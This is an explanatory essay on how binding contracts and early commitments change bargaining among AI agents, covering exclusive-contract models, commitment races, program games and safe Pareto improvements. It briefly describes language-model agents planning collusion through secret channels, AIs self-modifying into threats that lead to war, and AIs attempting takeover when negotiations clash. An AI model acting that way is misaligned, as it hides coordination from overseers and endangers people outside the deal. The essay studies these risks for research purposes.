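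If all three players throw away all their chips, each gets one third. Two players who swap chips can get half each and leave the third player with nothing, but whoever gives a chip first may get nothing in return. The networks learned by trial and error to throw all their chips away.

The researchers next let the networks propose contracts. On each turn, a player could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two players' proposals matched, the software forced both to take the agreed actions.

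| Players able to sign contracts | Usual result |
|---|---|
| None | One third each |
| Two | Half each for those two, nothing for the third |
| All three | Players compete to join a winning pair |

In another version, a player could break a contract but lost 1 point if it hadn't kept its promise within six turns. At first, the networks acted at random and broke most of their contracts, so they would have learned never to sign any. The researchers prevented this by making the networks propose matching contracts some of the time during training. Alliances then formed, although the players gave each other fewer chips than when the software enforced every promise.

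Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic output, though they caution that the game is only a toy. Players exchanged no chips without contracts and more with them. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because contracts increase trade without increasing the total prize, which is always 1. When two players ally, each gains one sixth and the third player loses one third.

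These older networks learned from scratch in one tiny game, so their results are weak evidence of how today's agents would behave. Language models already understand what an alliance is and can propose one in words. As described earlier, groups of them have planned to collude through secret channels and then often failed to follow through. Binding contracts could make such plans more effective.

### Efficient only for those at the table

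With both exclusive contracts and public projects, one person's decision to sign affects people who don't. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) covers many such cases with one model. One party, the proposer, makes public offers to several others, and each recipient's payoff may depend on what the others accept.

The proposer must give each recipient at least as much as it would get by refusing while the others accept. Assuming that the recipients respond in the way that suits the proposer best, its profit is

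everyone's combined payoff − the sum of what each recipient would get by refusing.

The proposer can therefore profit either by increasing the combined payoff or by making refusal less attractive. The table applies the formula to the incumbent and its three buyers.

| Buyers who sign | Combined payoff | Buyers' total from refusing | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 27 | 30 | −3 |
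| 2 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

If exactly two buyers sign, either of them could bring the rival in by refusing, so the incumbent must pay each of them 10. If all three sign, a single refusal wouldn't bring the rival in, so the incumbent needn't pay anyone. The third signature therefore raises the incumbent's profit by 20 without increasing the combined payoff.

Segal proves that the proposer chooses the terms with the highest combined payoff when others' contracts don't affect those who refuse to sign. There tend to be too many contracts when signing harms those who refuse, as with exclusive dealing, and too few when it helps them, as when people can enjoy a public project without paying for it.

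More flexible contracts can remove the waste while barely helping the buyers. Suppose the incumbent can make each buyer's terms depend on who else accepts. It offers to let the rival in if all three buyers pay it just under 10 each. If one buyer refuses, the other two are bound by exclusive contracts and the rival stays out. A buyer who expects the others to accept would lose 10 by refusing and save slightly less than that, so it accepts too. The rival enters and the combined payoff reaches 30, but nearly all of it goes to the incumbent, leaving the buyers barely better off than if the rival had been shut out.

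Ordinary contracts rarely depend on so many people's answers, but smart contracts easily can. Segal shows that such offers become ineffective in large groups if each person has even a small chance of failing to reply. With 1,000 people who each have a 1% chance of missing the message, everyone replies only about once in 23,000 attempts. Reliable agents would make these contracts workable in larger groups. If the chance of failure were 0.01%, all 1,000 would reply about 90% of the time.

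Segal notes that an outcome can be efficient in his sense and still be undesirable when the contract also affects people who receive no offer, such as final consumers.

### Whether outsiders could pay to be included

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people who suffer from an arrangement can pay the others to change it. The three buyers together lose 30 from exclusion, and the incumbent gains 21. If each buyer paid 8 to cancel the contracts, the incumbent would receive 24 and end up 3 better off, and each buyer would end up 2 better off. On this view, harmful contracts should last only when bargaining is expensive, and agents would make it much cheaper.

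Economic theory partly supports this reply. In *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, Gomes models parties that write and renegotiate contracts over time. He finds that they agree without delay if a contract among all of them is efficient. But everyone affected has to take part, which is often impossible.

The money is hard to collect when there are many buyers. A buyer that leaves the payment to others still benefits when the rival enters, so it gets 10 instead of 2. Three buyers can solve this by each pledging to pay only if the other two do. With 1,000 buyers, a pledge that requires everyone to take part will probably fail because someone doesn't reply. If the pledge requires only 950 participants, each buyer can hope to be one of the 50 that don't pay. The problem disappears if the rival can refuse to serve buyers that didn't contribute, but somebody then has to organise the collection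 and decide who has paid.

Some of the people a contract affects take no part in making it. The rival may not exist yet when the incumbent collects its signatures. Even if it does, it may have no money to outbid the incumbent, because in the model of Rasmusen and colleagues competition drives the price down to cost, which leaves the rival no profit and gives all the gains to the buyers. Future customers, people without an agent and people who never learn that the contract exists can't sign anything.

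Payment also rewards whoever creates the problem. The buyers who pay 24 keep only 6 of the 30 they would have had without the offer of exclusive contracts. The seller in the three-bidder auction could offer the bidders $115, slightly more than they gain from their contract, to give it up. The seller would then keep only $5 of its $120, and the next group of bidders would have a strong reason to publish the same contract.

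The order of signing also matters, because Coase's argument requires that people can change their agreements. If a smart contract has no cancellation clause, even a generous offer is too late once the contract is signed.

In other cases, there is no better agreement to reach. Suppose the winners in Gifting could divide the prize of 1 however they liked, and two allies agree on half each. The outsider can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, which both prefer. The abandoned ally can then offer one of the new pair a still better deal. Any division leaves some pair with no more than two thirds between them, and that pair could take the whole prize by forming an alliance. Bargaining can therefore go on forever unless a binding contract stops it. Each ally wants the other to be unable to leave, so the pair has reason to omit any clause that would let the outsider join by offering a better deal.

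## Races to commit first

When two parties both want a deal but disagree about the terms, each can get a larger share by binding itself before the other does. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, they lose the deal. Agents that can commit have a reason to hurry, because program games have many equilibria that divide the gains unequally, and a bidder can profit by publishing a contract before an auction starts.

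### The gain from giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained why having fewer options can help a bargainer. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to his 1956 article, where he argued that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it. A threat to walk away is usually hard to believe, because a poor deal still beats no deal. But if one side has made itself unable to accept a poor deal, the other side must give way or get nothing.

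In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Companies can make a similar commitment by delegating. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites research from 1987 on managers who are responsible only for keeping their company in a market, regardless of profit. This narrow responsibility changes how they respond to threats. The owner of an AI agent could instruct it to reject any poor offer and prevent it from changing that instruction.

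Suppose two agents have 10 units to split. Before seeing what the other does, each either waits or commits to demanding 8. If both wait, they split the 10 equally. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 2. If both commit, no deal is possible and both get nothing.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Commit** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Committing earns 3 more than waiting against an agent that waits, but 2 less against an agent that commits, so unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma, it isn't always the better choice. There are two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits, and each agent prefers the one in which it commits and earns 8.

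If nothing determines which agent gets its way, both may choose at random. Let p be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing earns 8(1 − p) on average and waiting earns 5(1 − p) + 2p. These are equal when p is 0.6, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent commits with probability 0.6. Both agents commit, and talks fail, 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Each agent earns 3.2 on average, compared with the 5 each would get if neither could commit.

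The damage depends on how much an agent can demand. For a demand d between 5 and 10, each agent commits with probability (d − 5)/5.

| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance that talks fail | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 64% | 1.8 |

Replicator dynamics leads to the same result. With a demand of 8, committed agents earn more than waiting ones when they make up less than 60% of the population, but earn less above 60%. Their share therefore settles at 60%, and the average payoff stays at 3.2.

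### Committing before thinking

Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger for AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, and it makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. An agent that learns that the other has committed to demanding 8 will accept 2, though it would rather have made its own commitment before it found out.

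Which agent commits "first" therefore depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London organisation that researches conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. Faster verification would shorten this delay, but agents that know about it could still both commit at the first opportunity.

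Thinking longer has a similar drawback. An agent that does so learns more about the game, but it may also work out what the other agent has committed to and then have to give way. Kokotajlo concludes that agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but that each has a reason to commit early. They may therefore make their most important commitments when they know least about the game.

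In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AIs think briefly about commitment races and then, to protect themselves from exploitation, modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, so when they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is the likely outcome, and he called his argument tentative, but he added in 2020 that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

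People rarely get into such situations, partly because they can't bind themselves at will. Kokotajlo argues that an AI could bind itself by altering its code, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less when the stakes are high enough.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason for less concern. Many ways of verifying a commitment require the other side's help, and nobody wants to help verify a threat against themselves. A kidnapper, for example, can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The exception is a threat carried out by a simple automatic device that anyone can understand from outside. Unfortunately, a device that rejects every offer below 8 is about as simple as a commitment can be, and much simpler than a detailed trade agreement.

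### Programs that insist on a fair share

Conditional commitments can make it pointless to commit first. Suppose one agent submits a program that refuses every demand above 5 and splits the 10 equally with any program that accepts an equal split. The other agent would get nothing by demanding 8, so it does best by accepting 5. If both submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another.

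A program that backs down gives no such protection. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting. Each principal gets 3 from its own favourite slot, 1 from the other's favourite, and 1 from a third slot. Without a meeting, both get nothing.

One program proposes its principal's favourite slot but accepts the other principal's favourite if the other program always insists on it. If each principal expects to face this program, each does best by submitting one that always insists on their own favourite. The two programs then insist on different slots, and the meeting never happens. The principals could read each other's code only after submitting their own, too late to change either program.

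Programs that refuse unfair demands also need a definition of fairness. Two identical agents will probably settle on an equal split, but real parties differ. Suppose agent A can use all 10 units while agent B can use only 5, and each unit an agent can use is worth 1 to it. Two standard definitions of a fair deal give different answers:

- **The Nash bargaining solution** maximises the product of the two agents' gains. It gives each agent 5 units.
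- **The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain. It gives A 6.67 units and B 3.33, two thirds of each agent's maximum.

If A's program accepts no less than the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B's accepts no less than the Nash share, their demands add up to 11.67. Each program would reach a deal with a counterpart that used the same definition, but together they both get nothing. Kokotajlo uses the same two definitions in his example of the AIs that go to war. Greater intelligence might not resolve the conflict, since neither agent has miscalculated.

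An agent can reduce the damage by refusing only some of the time. If it considers 5 fair, it can accept a demand of 8 with a probability just below 5/8, so that demanding 8 earns the other agent slightly less than 5 on average. For a demand of 6, the probability can be just below 5/6. Small disagreements about fairness then cause fewer failures than large ones, but even a one-unit difference prevents a deal about 17% of the time.

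### When agents have private information

Talks can also fail because one side misjudges what the other will accept. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss two countries close to war over some territory. To add illustrative numbers to their example, suppose the territory is worth 10 units and a war would do 1 unit of damage to each country. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows how strong its army is.

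A strong country 2 expects 7 − 1 = 6 from a war, while a weak one expects 2. Country 1 can avoid war for certain by offering 6, which leaves it with 4. If it offers 2, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 8, but a strong country 2 fights and country 1 expects only 2. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer earns it 6.8 on average, more than the 4 it would keep by offering 6, so it makes the low offer and risks a war.

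If a strong country 2 could prove its strength, both countries would gain from a deal that gave it 7 units and country 1 the remaining 3. But inspectors who assess its army would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains 2 units and country 2 loses 3, but if it attacks the other place, it loses 3. Without inspections, country 1 would have to guess and would lose 0.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection it would attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 4 units instead of the 6 it expects from war. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

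DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional as well. Country 2's program reveals its information only to a program that has already committed to the 7–3 split and to not attacking. Country 1 gets proof that it should make a better offer, but it can't exploit what else it learns. They prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, in which every player, whatever it privately knows, gets at least what it could get if the others punished it.

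The result assumes that players can withhold information but can't fake it. It also doesn't determine who gets the savings from avoiding war. When country 2 is strong, any deal that gives it between 6 and 8 is at least as good as war for both sides, so they could still race to commit to their preferred share.

### The advantage of being predictable

Predicting what another agent will do can give that agent power over the predictor. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík and colleagues study games where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and see its move in advance. If the player gives up so little that it always simulates, the simulated player effectively moves first.

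Suppose that in the game of splitting 10 units, agent A always simulates agent B before choosing. B's owner can have B demand 8, knowing that A will see this and accept 2. Talks never fail, so the agents' combined payoff rises from 6.4 to 10. But A gets 2, less than the 3.2 it expected when neither agent could see the other's move. A does worse with better information because B's owner knows A will act on it.

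Kovařík and colleagues give another example, closer to a threat. It is a game in which player 1 chooses a row and may simulate player 2, who chooses a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Right always earns player 2 one unit less than Left. Without simulation, player 2 therefore chooses Left and player 1 chooses Down, so player 2 earns 1 and player 1 earns 2. If player 1 simulates, player 2 can choose Right, which makes Up the better reply. Player 2 then earns 2 and player 1 earns only 1. Player 2 chooses Right, which would otherwise be wasteful, because player 1 will see the choice and adjust. This can happen even if simulation is free and voluntary.

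Simulation can also prevent cooperation. Two players could earn 100 each from a joint business, but player 2 must protect the profits with a four-letter password. If player 1 can simulate player 2's choice of password, it can steal the money, so player 2 refuses to start the business. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) mentions a different kind of threat, in which someone simulates an agent and threatens to torture the simulated copy unless it cooperates. An agent that can't tell whether it is the copy might give in. The threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about what happens in the real world, even if that agent is in a simulation.

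Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always makes its best reply to what it sees. An agent could avoid exploitation by committing to ignore the simulation, but it would have to commit before seeing the result, which gives it another reason to commit early.

### Ways out of the race

Some readers answered Kokotajlo that knowledge matters more than speed. A permanent commitment is harmful if circumstances change, so an agent that can really bind itself should be reluctant to do so. This is a good argument when agents know little about what they are dividing. Suppose an agent commits to demanding 8 of the 10 units, but there might turn out to be only 6. The demand would then be impossible to meet, and the agent would get nothing. Against an agent that waits, committing is worthwhile only if the chance of there being only 6 units is below 50%.

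But Kovařík and colleagues' examples show that knowing more about the other agent's commitments, as distinct from knowing more about the world, can be a disadvantage. An agent that has carefully studied its rival may be the one that gives way. Uncertainty about the world makes agents more cautious, but once they have resolved it, they still have a reason to commit before learning about each other.

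Others suggested that an agent could refuse to reward early commitments. If everyone knew it would never accept 2, nobody would gain by demanding 8. But a rival that committed before learning of this policy can't respond to it. Suppose a share r of rivals are already committed to 8 and the rest will adapt to whatever policy they see. An agent that refuses gets nothing from the committed rivals and 5 from the others, or 5(1 − r) on average. An agent that accepts 2 gets 2 from everyone, because the adaptable rivals also demand 8 once they see that it will accept. Refusing is better only if r is below 60%.

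Refusing to give in to bullying is also a commitment, so an agent has to adopt it early for it to work. Kokotajlo's two AIs had both done so, and they went to war because each classified the other's reasonable demand as bullying.

Another suggestion was to leave commitments open to revision. An agent could demand 8 but promise to back down if it discovers that the other agent has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other agent may exploit this promise by making a high demand. Each agent may therefore prefer a commitment it can't revise. Revision is safer if an agent reconsiders only the consequences of failing to agree, not its demand.

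### Making failure less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a way to do this in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players' representatives would have played, so nobody has to predict which equilibrium they would reach. For example, DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two sides that would otherwise go to war over territory. The two sides could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Each side would then have the same chance of getting the territory without having to fight for it.

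A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a principal gives its agent the added goal of preventing others from burning their own money. The agent responds to a threat to burn money just as it would to a threat to harm the principal. If the threatener would lose slightly less by burning the money than by causing the harm, it will prefer to threaten to burn the money. The agent gives in as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

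Suppose the two agents splitting 10 units arrange to get 2 each, instead of 0, when their demands clash. If each still commits with probability 0.6, their demands clash with probability 0.36, so each agent's expected share rises by 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, to 3.92.

But committing has also become less risky. An agent now gets 2 against a committed opponent whether it waits or commits. If the opponent waits, the agent gets 8 by committing and 5 by waiting. In the new symmetric equilibrium, both agents always commit and get 2 each, which leaves them worse off than when failure gave them nothing.

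| Payoff to each when both commit | Each expects if behaviour stays the same | Chance of committing if agents adjust | Each expects if agents adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 0.60 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions meant to prevent it. Participation independence means an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side accepts the softer outcome. Foreknowledge independence means an agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known the other side would refuse the softer outcome.

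An agent that always commits because it expects the softer outcome can satisfy participation independence, since it would demand 8 from anyone. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have committed with a probability of only 0.6 if it had expected failure to yield nothing. Preserving the 3.92 in this game therefore depends on foreknowledge independence. The centre's researchers haven't settled which condition agents would require of each other.

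A principal could satisfy foreknowledge independence by building an agent that treats a clash as worth 0, even though the principal will receive 2. The agent would then keep committing with probability 0.6. But each principal has a reason to cheat. If the other agent commits with probability 0.6, an agent that always commits earns 8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4, while its opponent gets only 2. The principals therefore need to verify both how each other's agents value a clash and what the agents will do when one happens.

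The centre notes that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, which gives it more reason to restrain its demands than an agent that sets them first and has no stake in those threats.

### Whether agents would agree

DiGiovanni and colleagues examine whether agents would choose such arrangements for themselves. In their model, each player submits a program containing its original strategy and a proposal for what to do if the original strategies lead to an inefficient outcome. If both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original strategies.

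A player provably never expects to do worse by using a program that is willing to renegotiate, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for this willingness. In the game of splitting 10 units, renegotiation matters only when both players would otherwise get nothing. But they must still agree on an improvement. If, after a clash, each proposes 6 for itself and 4 for the other, their demands conflict again.

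To avoid this, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program accepts. A fixed rule then picks an efficient outcome from those both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions about punishment, players are willing to include enough outcomes that each is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Here the efficient outcomes are 5–5, 8–2 and 2–8, so each agent is guaranteed at least 2.

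An agent can safely offer this much because a rival already gets 2 by giving way to a committed opponent. If the fallback gave the rival 3, the rival would do better by clashing than by giving way. But the guarantee doesn't prevent moral hazard, since the agents also get 2 if both always commit. The guarantee also depends on which demands are possible. If the agents could demand all 10 units, the lowest efficient payoff, and so the guarantee, would be 0.

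The proofs assume that the players choose their programs independently, but in a commitment race, one player may announce its choice to influence the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it still needs to check this. It has also found a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback even to an agent that renegotiates more aggressively because of it. The researchers think they can fix this by making the offer conditional, but they haven't confirmed that this works.

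Agents could also rule out renegotiation by committing too hastily. An agent that has promised never to accept less than 8 can't accept 2 after a clash. Developers could cause a similar problem by accident. The centre's example is a rule that an AI must never change its goals without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach any humans.

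### What experiments show so far

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let language models bind themselves before bargaining. In the coloured-board games described earlier, the player who opened negotiations got the larger share of the promised points, but its opening offer wasn't binding. Nobody knows whether models would commit at the 60% rate predicted for the game of splitting 10 units.

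Researchers have begun testing parts of the proposed remedy. Early experiments tried to get language-model agents to respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. Additional training and software built around the models did this more precisely than instructions alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. In its April 2026 agenda, it reported informally that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

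### Who else is hurt when talks fail

When a negotiation fails, the two agents lose 10 units between them, but outsiders may lose far more. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over which values to give a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Everyone else would suffer if the two failed to agree, despite having no part in the negotiation.

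In this example, the AIs could agree that if their demands clash, each will attempt to take over without using the doomsday device. Both AIs prefer that to use of the device, and so would almost everyone else. But the agreement qualifies as a safe Pareto improvement based on its effects on the two AIs, and other people would still face the attempted takeovers.

Outsiders benefit only if the arrangement makes failure less harmful to them. Suppose they lose 10 units whenever talks in the splitting game fail. At a failure rate of 36%, they lose 3.6 on average. If the agents insure only themselves against failure and then always commit, outsiders lose 10 every time. If the agents replace the harmful conflict with a lottery, outsiders lose nothing even when every negotiation fails.

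Automatic commitments can hurt outsiders even when nobody has refused a demand, because a device that reliably carries out a threat will also do so when its sensors are wrong. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses Cold War systems designed to launch nuclear weapons with little human intervention, and notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches.

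Sometimes, though, outsiders are better off when the agents fail to agree. If the 10 units are the extra profits from a cartel, a dispute over how to divide them may leave the sellers competing and their customers paying less.
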